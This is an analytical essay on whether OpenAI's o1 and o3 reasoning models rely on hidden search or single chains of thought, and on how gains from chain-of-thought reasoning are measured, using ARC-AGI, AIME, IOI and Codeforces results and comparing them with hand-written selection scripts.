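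Lambert had changed his mind by December. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, 2024), which also reports Rush's list, describes o1 as one long chain of thought, trained mainly on whether the final answer was right. Lambert now thought OpenAI could have made the graph without controlling how long the model reasoned, by sampling many answers, grouping them by how many tokens the model had happened to use, and plotting each group's accuracy. He had also seen phrases like "wait, let me check that" appear in his own group's models when they ran RLVR for longer than was useful, so backtracking no longer seemed to require a separate search program.

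His new account still involved more than guess and check, since he expected OpenAI to use other language models during training to find where a failed chain had gone wrong and to write a better continuation. A reader suggested in the comments that a developer could run a search during training, join a rejected answer and a better one into a single chain, and train the model to write chains like it. The finished model would then appear to search while writing a single chain from start to finish, so a model trained with search need not search when it is used.

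The day after o1's launch, OpenAI staff answered developers' questions online, and Blaho (2024), an engineer at another company, posted a summary. By his account, the o1 team said that o1 is a model trained to generate long chains of thought and "is not a 'system'", and that prompting alone could not bring GPT-4o's chains of thought up to the same level. Lambert knew of the claim that o1 is not a system when he wrote his September post, but thought it might not be the whole story.

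In December, after OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese wrote a thread about the o models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports him as saying that they are still "just" large language models, and that o3 did better than o1 because OpenAI had scaled up the reinforcement learning. A graph from the launch of the final version of o3 supports his explanation of the improvement. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the graph shows that o3 used about ten times as much training compute as o1, most likely counting only the reasoning training.

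These statements come from the people best placed to know, and they agree with one another. R1-Zero made them easier to believe, because its published method reached about the same AIME score as o1 without tree search or scores for individual steps. This shows that the simpler method is enough, though OpenAI may have used a more complicated one. But the main reason for assuming a hidden search was that nobody outside OpenAI knew how to get such results without one until R1-Zero's method was published in January 2025.

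### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The result hardest to reconcile with a single chain came from ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzles that ARC Prize had used to test the preview of o1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links each pair, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 non-public tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later estimated the cost per task at $26 for the lower-compute setting and $4,560 for the higher, compared with the roughly $5 per task it had paid people.

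François Chollet, who created the puzzles, concluded that o3 was something new. He suggested, in what he called speculation, that it searches through possible chains of thought as AlphaZero searches through moves, with a second model judging which are promising. In his view, a language model by itself can only fetch and apply patterns it has already stored, whereas a search can recombine them to fit a new task. The search would also explain why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, far more than fits in a context window.

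The published token counts suggest a simpler explanation. ARC Prize ran o3 with 6 samples per task at the lower setting and 1,024 at the higher. The higher setting used 5.7 billion tokens on the 100 tasks, and as Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) pointed out, that comes to about 55,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for one chain of thought. The lower setting used 33.5 million tokens over 600 samples, which gives almost exactly the same average. The extra compute on these tasks went into more samples rather than longer ones. On 400 public tasks the averages were less regular, at about 46,000 tokens per sample for the lower setting and 23,000 for the higher, but again the samples did not get longer.

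Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI said how the samples were combined into one answer. Lambert thought a majority vote was likely, which OpenAI had used in its published results for o1. In a forum thread titled *o3*, one participant argued that o3 must build a tree of thoughts, since it could not otherwise spend thousands of dollars on a task. The participant later passed on a rumour that o3 had simply written about a thousand separate chains and submitted the most common answer.

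Voting could account for a large gain even if the model stays the same and no sample influences another. Suppose that the right grid appears in 20% of samples and no particular wrong grid appears in more than 5%. With six samples, there is about a two-in-three chance that the right grid appears no more than once, so the vote often fails. With 1,024 samples, the right grid should appear about 205 times and any one wrong grid no more than about 51 times, so the vote almost always succeeds.

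The token counts cannot rule out a search inside each sample, because 55,000 tokens could also cover a small search tree. They also cannot rule out a second model that picked the winning sample. But they do remove Chollet's best evidence for search, the enormous total number of tokens.

### The model and the way it was run

Several of the best-known scores belong to a model together with a procedure for choosing among its attempts.

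| Model and test | Attempts per problem | How one answer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 1 | No choice needed | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 64 | Majority vote | 13.4% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 1 | No choice needed | 74.4% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 64 | Majority vote | 83.3% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 1,000 | Learned scoring function | 93% |
| Early o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 6 | Not disclosed | 75.7% |
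| Early o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 1,024 | Not disclosed | 87.5% |

For o1, the single-attempt score shows what training contributed without voting across samples. ARC Prize's post gives no single-attempt score for o3, because even the lower-compute setting drew six samples, so we can't tell how much of the 75.7% a single chain would have achieved.

Choosing among finished attempts, known as best-of-N sampling, is part of the scaffold but is not a script. If o3 only voted among its attempts, the model still produced each chain of thought itself from start to finish. If the early o3 instead ran a search guided by an outside judge, as Chollet suggested, it was closer to a script, because a program decided which line of thought to pursue. The public evidence favours voting, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

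OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the puzzles in the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so some of the improvement over o1 may come from practice on similar puzzles rather than from better reasoning in general. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

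## How gains from a chain of thought are measured

A gain from a chain of thought is the difference between two scores, so its size depends on what the researchers counted and which baseline they used. OpenAI's AIME scores for o1, for example, ranged from 74.4% to 93%, depending on how many attempts the model made and how OpenAI chose among them. Researchers commonly use five measures.

| Measure | What it shows |
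|---|---|
| Pass@1 | How often a single attempt is right |
| Majority vote | How often the most common answer among many attempts is right |
| Pass@k | How often at least one of k attempts is right |
| Accuracy at a fixed token budget | How often the model is right when it may write only a set amount |
| Thinking on and off | How much one model gains from its own reasoning mode |

### One attempt or many

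Pass@1 is closest to the experience of a user who asks once and takes the answer. A majority vote scores a system that can make many attempts but cannot check them. Pass@k gives credit for a problem if any of k attempts succeeds, even if nobody could tell which one. This can be realistic for code, since a programmer can run tests to find the program that works. A mathematics exam has no such test, so there pass@k shows which problems the model can solve within k attempts. Researchers therefore use it to study whether a base model could already solve the problems its trained version solves.

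The standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The researcher generates n samples for a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the c samples that are right. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 16 samples are right and k is 4. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the sixteen, and 1,001 of them contain only wrong samples, so pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

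Calculating the chance of at least one success in four attempts directly from the observed success rate gives too low a result on average. For example, 2 successes in 16 attempts is a rate of 12.5%, which gives 1 − 0.875^4, or 41%. The bias arises because each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

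The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. For example, on a test of two problems, a base model with a 5% chance of solving each would score 5% with one attempt and 96% with 64. A trained model with a 90% chance on one problem and none on the other would score 45% with one attempt and never exceed 50%. The base model would overtake it at 14 attempts. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, even though the base model can solve a problem that the trained model never does. Researchers have found crossings like this between real models, which is why pass@k is so prominent in the argument over whether training adds ability.

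A vote would change the ranking of these two models again. The trained model would score about 50%, because the right answer would almost always win on the problems where the model gives it in 90% of attempts. The base model gives the right answer in only 5% of attempts, so that answer wins only if no wrong answer is more common. If each problem has a wrong answer that the base model gives much more often, the model could score 96% on pass@64 and close to zero on a vote over the same 64 attempts.

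### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also score well on pass@k by luck. A program that guesses at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers will hit the right one 23% of the time in 256 guesses, and 64% of the time in 1,024. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses will include the right answer 90% of the time. A base model may do better than random guessing, because the wording of a problem often rules out most of the possible answers.

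One proposed fix is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with CoT-Pass@K, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the pass@k formula but replaces c with the number of samples in which both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If only one of the two right answers in the earlier example had sound reasoning, the score would fall from 45% to 25%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024, whereas the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k.

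With 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems, two models produce more than 60,000 chains, which are hard to grade by hand. Wen and colleagues used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to grade each chain several times, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Because verdicts on the same chain sometimes conflicted, Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which accepted a chain if any, most or all of its verdicts were favourable.

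Even a small error rate matters when a single accepted chain is enough to count a problem as solved. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 100 of its attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such chains. The chance that at least one passes is then 87%. Such errors would raise the base model's score, so they cannot explain why the trained model stayed ahead. Wrongly rejecting the base model's sound chains could explain it. The judge was trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, and it might mark a short but sound solution as incomplete because it does not resemble that output. Accepting a chain on any favourable verdict protects against occasional wrong rejections, but not against a consistent bias towards chains like those the judge was trained on.

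Lucky answers also affect pass@1. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but according to the judge, a substantial share of those answers rested on flawed reasoning.

### Accuracy at a fixed token budget

A reasoning model's attempt may be many times as long as another model's, so equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal computation. One solution is to limit the number of tokens. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a single limit to the reasoning and answer together, using Qwen3-8B, a model whose thinking mode can be switched on or off.

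On GSM8K's word problems, accuracy under a 256-token limit was 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with it on. At 512 tokens, the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. Thinking matched the other mode only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where responses averaged 744 tokens with thinking on and 153 with it off. Thinking scored lower mainly because the limit cut the chains off, which happened in 98.6% of thinking responses at 256 tokens.

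Nie and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. If F is the share of chains that finish within the budget, then

accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished chains) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of cut-off chains)

At 512 tokens this is 37.4% × 99.0% + 62.6% × 31.8%, or the observed 56.9%. The formula is true by definition, but it shows whether a low score comes from bad reasoning or a tight limit. The chains that finish early probably belong to easier questions, so accuracy across all chains would not necessarily reach 99.0% with a higher limit.

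The token budget at which a model scores as well with thinking on as with it off depends on the problems and the model. On the harder MATH-500, accuracy at 2,048 tokens was still lower with thinking on (54.8%) than with it off (68.4%). Larger models in the same family wrote longer chains and lost more accuracy when the budget was tight. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, a model with 27 billion parameters scored 18.4% with thinking on and 95.5% with it off. Because the same model's reasoning can look useless at one budget and valuable at another, a curve over many budgets is much more informative than a single score.

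### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing one model's results with thinking switched on and off measures only what the extra thinking adds. The model's parameters are the same in both modes, which removes many of the usual differences between models. The comparison does not measure what reasoning training contributed, because the model has had that training in both modes.

Comparing a model's accuracy with thinking on and off may not properly measure the gain from a chain of thought, because models often go on reasoning when thinking is off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some inference in 99.9% of its open-ended answers. A strict instruction to answer without any reasoning reduced such reasoning across the models, but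 only about 40% of open-ended responses then gave only the answer. Average accuracy on the open-ended questions fell by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled. Accuracy on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions changed much less.

Many models now have several levels of thinking instead of an on/off switch. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) treats each level of a model as a separate test-taker and compares neighbouring levels. Moving from medium to high helped most on logical reasoning, by 0.26 on the benchmark's scale, which would raise a 50% chance of answering a typical question correctly to roughly 56%. The gain was about half as large on world knowledge, as Brown's remark about the capital of Bhutan would suggest. For GPT 5.4 Pro, moving from high to the top level added only 0.012, well within the margin of error.

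More thinking can also leave a score unchanged or lower it. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% on following instructions with thinking on and 75.0% with it off, though the error ranges barely overlapped. GPT-5's score on the same test rose from 70.2% at its minimal thinking level to 88.6% at its highest.

### What "think step by step" still adds

The words "Let's think step by step" produced large gains in 2022. The gain they produce in a current model depends largely on how the researcher obtains the answer without them. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the direct answer too.

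Researchers compared two ways of getting a direct answer from a model. In the first, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the second, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, a step-by-step prompt raised its score by 2.7 points over the first method and by 16.0 points over the second.

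Qwen4-Max wrote more than 16 tokens in 79% of the answers it gave on request, although the prompt had asked for no working. If these long answers do about as well as a full chain of thought, and short ones about as well as forced answers, a chain-of-thought prompt can improve only the remaining 21%. Multiplying the gain over forced answers, 16.0, by 0.21 gives 3.4, close to the measured gain of 2.7 over answers given on request. The same correction worked less well on GSM8K and failed on questions about Wikipedia passages, where a long reply was often just a long name.

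The choice between these baselines also affects which models seem to benefit more from a chain of thought. Among 29 open-weight models, switching baselines reversed the ranking by gain for about one pair in five. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven of eight model series when the baseline used requested answers, but in only four when it used forced answers.

The 2.7-point gain is the relevant figure for deciding whether to add the phrase to a prompt. The 16.0-point figure is closer to how much Qwen4-Max benefits from writing out its reasoning, though starting a reply and cutting it short can harm an answer in other ways. The phrase adds little because the model now mostly writes out its reasoning without it, so the small gain doesn't show that the written steps have stopped mattering.

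These figures come from models with their reasoning mode off. There is less evidence for models with it on, and the results are mixed. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a finding that chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on a range of tasks from cognitive psychology. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that worked examples in the prompt could also harm such models' performance. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples improve these models' reasoning and reduce overthinking.

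An instruction may still be useful for making a model think longer. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* recommends telling models to "think hard", because they otherwise vary in how long they think. In its example, ChatGPT-5 miscounted the references in a document after less than five seconds of thought, then counted them correctly in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. This is one anecdote, but it suggests a different use for such prompts, which is to set the amount of reasoning in a model that can already reason.

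### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, since going from 50% to 60% may be much easier than going from 89% to 99%. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used a different unit. They asked how much more pre-training compute a model would have needed to match its reasoning-trained version, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

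1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the compute used for the model without reasoning training.

If the curve predicts 50% for the original model and 75% for one with ten times its compute, a reasoning version that scores 75% has a gain of 10. The estimated gain for o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Across all the benchmarks and model pairs tested, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the originals.

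Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and compared the older model with the newer one, first with extended thinking off and then with it on. The two effects came out roughly equal. Because they multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

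Epoch AI called several parts of its own method "quite suspicious". Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some longer thinking was counted as training. The curve leaves out other improvements in how developers train models. The analysis had few data points, some tests may have been in the training data, and pairing the models involved guesswork, since o3 might have been built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The gain also varied by subject. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and benchmarks tend to consist of the easily checked tasks that suit reasoning models best.

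Two months later, Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same data to correct for the difference in length. Ord plotted each score against the number of tokens the model wrote, and the scores for the various settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He extended the line to the length of the older model's answers to estimate what the newer model would have scored at that length.

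| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from greater length | Share from greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's figures show how much of the gain users have to pay for each time they ask a question, but not how much would have happened without training. As Ord says, the training taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long. Just making a model write more seems to achieve much less, since adding "Wait" has had inconsistent results. To find out how much of the gain came from computation alone, someone would have to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same number of tokens, perhaps through a script or a vote among many attempts, and measure how well it did.

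Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes Ord's wider conclusion that recent progress depends on ever costlier answers. Larger tasks take more work for people too, so it compares the cost of using a model with the cost of paying a person for the same task. If a new model can do larger tasks at the same fraction of the human cost, the improvement does not come from spending more on each answer relative to the human cost. This argument is good for models that take on longer and longer projects, but weaker for a fixed exam, where the questions stay the same and using 30 times the tokens costs 30 times as much.

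Later work from Epoch AI measures the pace of progress instead. On its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration came some months before o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast, best described those three. But greater test-time compute, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning had all arrived within the same few months, so the trends can't separate their effects. The three measures are also weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming.

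A single number may not be enough to describe the gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that some improvements are worth more in larger models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at one scale, and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. If reasoning training behaves similarly, a tenfold gain over GPT-4o would be a poor guide to the gain over a much larger or smaller model. Developers also publish too little about their post-training for outsiders to work out a trend.

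### What can distort a comparison

Unequal compute is probably the most common problem in measuring gains from a chain of thought. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, so a single answer from the same model without it is a weak baseline. A majority vote over 10 to 20 such answers would be fairer.

Test contamination can distort the measured gain in either direction. If a base model saw the test problems in pre-training, it may recall a solution within a few attempts, and reasoning training will seem to add little. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out for MATH-500, which their base model did well on after a few tries. The 2025 AIME, by contrast, appeared after that model's training data ended. If the test problems appear in the reasoning training data instead, the gain will look too large.

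A reasoning model and the model it is compared with may also differ in more than reasoning training. Companies rarely say which model they started from, and mid-training can teach a model much of its reasoning before reasoning training begins. For example, as Epoch AI notes, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so the difference between V3 and the published R1 understates what reasoning training contributed.

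Answer format can greatly affect scores. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in two other forms. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B scored 77.8% on the originals, 78.9% on yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer was right, and 52.6% on open questions that required it to produce the number. Random guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no version and almost nothing on the open one, so the similar multiple-choice and yes-or-no scores don't represent similar ability.

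A strict marking program can reject correct answers. When Ariel and colleagues asked one large Qwen model for a direct answer in a box, it left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies on GSM8K. Strict marking would have counted all of those as wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the checking program can read, so it also teaches the required format. Some of a trained model's lead over its base model may come from learning that format.

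### A fair comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reasoning training does more for a model than a good script would. A fair test would have these features:

1. Both systems start from the same base model. If one gets extra training on worked solutions or on following instructions, so does the other.
2. The script's author can use the same practice problems as the training run, and neither side sees the test.
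3. The researcher counts all the tokens each system uses, including criticism, abandoned branches and losing votes. Each system runs at several budgets, and the results include the share of answers that the limit cut off.
4. The test has several hundred problems written after the training data ended, with answers that are hard to guess. A score near 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which would hide most of the differences worth finding.
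5. Each system makes many attempts at every problem. The researcher calculates pass@1, the majority vote and pass@k from the same attempts, and publishes the success rate for each problem so that readers can see whether the systems solve different ones.
6. The marking accepts a right answer in any format. People who do not know which system wrote a solution check the reasoning in a sample.
7. Any direct-answer score comes with an account of how the researcher obtained it and how often the replies were long, as Ariel and colleagues recommend. They also averaged each gain over 24 versions of the prompt.

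Outsiders cannot run this test on o1, because OpenAI has not released the model that o1 was trained from. They could run it on a fully open model such as OLMo-3.

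## Hand-written strategies compared with o1 and o3

Two early studies compared OpenAI's reasoning models with hand-written strategies. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared o1 with several scripted methods run on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared o3 with an earlier system that relied on a hand-written procedure for programming contests, and concluded that strategies learned in training had replaced that procedure. The models are now old, and OpenAI has retired some of them, but the second study is still the most direct evidence on whether training can replace a script.

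### Scripted GPT-4o against o1

Wu, Peng and colleagues compared four hand-written strategies with o1-preview, the preview version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model. In best-of-N, GPT-4o chose among four or eight of its own answers. A step-wise version broke the problem into subproblems and made a similar choice at each step. The other two strategies were Self-Refine and an "agent workflow", which split a task into parts and used instructions written for that kind of task.

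The comparison used four tests. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, and Collie has writing tasks with constraints, such as writing exactly three sentences without the word "of". The other two were the easiest level of USACO, an American programming contest, and 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The scores are percentages.

| System | HotpotQA | Collie | USACO | AIME |
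|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 13.1 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o, best of 8 | 16.4 | 38.5 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o, step-wise best of 4 | 15.7 | 19.6 | 0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, Self-Refine | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o, agent workflow | 15.0 | 46.1 | 22.2 | 15.6 |
| o1-preview | 14.6 | 34.1 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| o1-mini | 15.3 | 53.5 | 12.2 | 62.0 |

On AIME, the best of the four methods added about three points to GPT-4o's score, while o1-preview scored almost four times as high as GPT-4o and o1-mini five times as high. On programming, the workflow raised GPT-4o's score from 5.0% to 22.2%, which was higher than o1-mini's score but half of o1-preview's.

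The workflow also beat o1-preview on Collie, by 46.1% to 34.1%, but GPT-4o was already nine points ahead of o1-preview without a script, and the workflow added less than three more. The result mostly reflects a weakness of o1-preview that later reasoning models did not share. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives Collie scores of 98.4% for o3 and 65.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because Wu, Peng and colleagues used a harder selection of the questions.

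The HotpotQA scores are too close to rank the systems, since a score of 15% on 274 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. In a side experiment on the same test, accuracy rose to 33% when people chose among four answers from GPT-4o, but stayed below 15% when GPT-4o or either of two specialised judging models chose. GPT-4o had often written a right answer that the automatic judges failed to pick.

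The study has several weaknesses. For AIME, the "workflow" was a single customised version of ChatGPT called "math solver", and for USACO it was another called "code copilot". Wu and colleagues do not describe the instructions or tools behind them, so the AIME score is poor evidence about multi-step scripts. They also did not match compute across methods. The intermediate steps in step-wise best-of-N averaged only about 260 tokens on AIME, which is very little for such difficult problems.

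The paper's text and table disagree in places:

- One passage says that the HotpotQA and Collie selections dropped the questions that most of the other models got wrong. Another says that they dropped the ones most models got right, which fits better with the lower scores after the selection.
- The text reports that Self-Refine slightly improved most results. In the table, it is below plain GPT-4o on three tests out of four.
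- The text puts step-wise best-of-N below 12% on Collie, but the table has 19.55% for the version with four samples.
- Scores of exactly 44% and 62% are impossible on 90 problems, since they would mean 39.6 and 55.8 right answers. The paper does not mention averaging over several runs, which could explain them.

The zeros for Self-Refine probably come partly from formatting. Wu and colleagues suspected that repeated revision made GPT-4o drift from the required format, and a better script might have prevented that. The small differences in the table therefore deserve little trust. The AIME gap is much larger, and unequal compute can't easily explain all of it. In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 AIME, o1-preview scored 44.6% with one attempt, while GPT-4o scored 13.4% with a vote among 64 attempts.

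Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, came closer to a fair test. They compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model without reasoning training, with a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They allowed the ordinary model up to 256 samples per question and also tried scripted methods such as rounds of revision. The ordinary model improved but did not catch up with the reasoning version, which needed far less compute. It was competitive only at very small compute budgets. Wang and colleagues describe this as a limit that no amount of compute can overcome, but tests with up to 256 samples cannot establish that. They also did not test separately trained judges, which might have chosen better among the samples.

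### The script behind o1-ioi

OpenAI's comparison used the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, some of which are easier versions of the full problem, and contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem.

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. It then added a procedure for choosing what to submit:

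1. The program split each problem into its subtasks and wrote a separate prompt for each one, leaving out the others.
2. It sampled 10,000 solutions for each subtask.
3. It prompted the model to write programs that generate random test inputs, and other programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. It kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, until it had 256.
4. It ran all the solutions on these inputs and put solutions with identical outputs into the same cluster.
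5. It scored each solution with a learned scoring function and took off points for errors on the generated inputs or failures on the contest's public examples. A cluster's score was the average for its members, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it.
6. It submitted up to 50 solutions, rotating among the subtasks from the hardest down. After solving a subtask, it stopped submitting to it. If a harder subtask included the solved one, it discarded any solution to the harder one that gave different outputs on the solved part.

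The clusters and penalties kept the program from using up its submissions on many copies of one mistake. People designed the procedure, but the size of the penalties came from a random search that OpenAI ran on earlier olympiads.

Most of o1-ioi's hand-written strategy consists of selecting among finished attempts. The prompts were fixed in advance, but they did not tell the model how to work out a solution. It had already been trained to reason, and it could write and run code within a single attempt. OpenAI's study therefore compares ways to check and choose programs, and provides much less evidence about scripts that lead a model without reasoning training through a problem.

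o1-ioi entered the 2024 olympiad under contest conditions, with ten hours for the six problems, and scored 213 points. This put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI calculated that 50 random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure was worth 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The procedure had recovered little more than a quarter of the 206 points that random selection left behind.

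Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) tested more than 40 other models on the same olympiad, with 50 samples per subtask and selection rules based on OpenAI's. No model reached a medal, though o1 came close to bronze. Hugging Face warned that its rules favored longer answers, which might disadvantage models without reasoning training.

### Codeforces ratings

OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming website that rates its competitors much as chess players are rated. If two competitors have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

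1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| Early o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The full procedure raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, enough to finish ahead of o1-ioi without it about 91% of the time. The simplest part, rejecting programs that failed the public tests, accounted for 285 of those points. o3 was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi with the full procedure, which implies that o3 would finish ahead about 95% of the time.

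### How o3 checked its own programs

For the olympiad, OpenAI gave o3 each problem in a single prompt, without dividing it into subtasks. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold, though OpenAI ran the test after the live contest.

OpenAI also reported that o3 often tested its own work in a way that resembled part of the o1-ioi procedure. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 wrote a second, brute-force program for the same problem, which would be too slow for the contest but simple enough to trust. It then ran both programs on small inputs and compared their outputs.

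In the published example, o3 generated random strings of the letters a and b, up to four letters long. For each string, it listed the possible answers with the brute-force program and compared some of them with the output of its fast program. The test would have stopped at any mismatch and printed the input that caused it, but there was none, and the test reported success.

A brute-force program provides an answer that is probably right, whereas clustering only shows which programs agree, and many programs can share a mistake. o3 could also repair its program after a failed test, while the o1-ioi procedure could only choose a different one. But tests on four-letter strings can't show whether a program is fast enough for large inputs or fails on them.

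### Whether learned strategies replaced the script

OpenAI concluded that techniques like this one were a "more than adequate replacement" for the hand-written procedure. The argument has four premises:

1. The procedure raised o1-ioi's scores.
2. o3 scored higher without the procedure.
3. o3 did for itself the checking that the procedure had supplied.
4. This checking explains o3's higher scores.

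The procedure appears to have helped o1-ioi, which gained 57 olympiad points and 407 Codeforces rating points with it. o3 scored higher without the procedure, but it still had help from outside the model. At the olympiad, a program chose 50 answers from 1,024 by a fixed rule. On Codeforces, o3 had ten submissions per problem, and a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 samples to decide which to submit.

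The appendix to OpenAI's paper shows how much that ranking mattered. On one Codeforces problem, only 6 of the 1,162 samples were right, so ten random submissions would have had about a 5% chance of including a right one. With the ranking, the first submission was right. On 17 problems, ten random submissions had a chance of success above zero but below 50%. Random selection would have solved about two of these on average, while o3 solved 11 with the ranking. The rating of 2724 therefore reflects both o3 and a separate selector, although nobody wrote the selector's rules for programming contests.

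The evidence that o3 did its own checking is one published example and OpenAI's statement that it "often" did so. OpenAI did not report how often o3 wrote brute-force programs, or whether its answers were more accurate when it did. The example's caption describes the check as only partly implementing the o1-ioi strategy. o3 did not, for instance, compare thousands of its own solutions or plan how to use 50 submissions.

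The claim that this checking explains the higher scores is the weakest part of the argument, because o3 differed from o1-ioi in many other ways. It had much more reinforcement learning. The version that took the olympiad test was also later than the one with the Codeforces rating and had trained on newer data, though OpenAI reports that this data ended before the 2024 olympiad and that a search found none of the olympiad problems in it. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's base model, which may have been better than o1's. Any of these differences could have raised the scores by improving o3's first drafts, even without checking.

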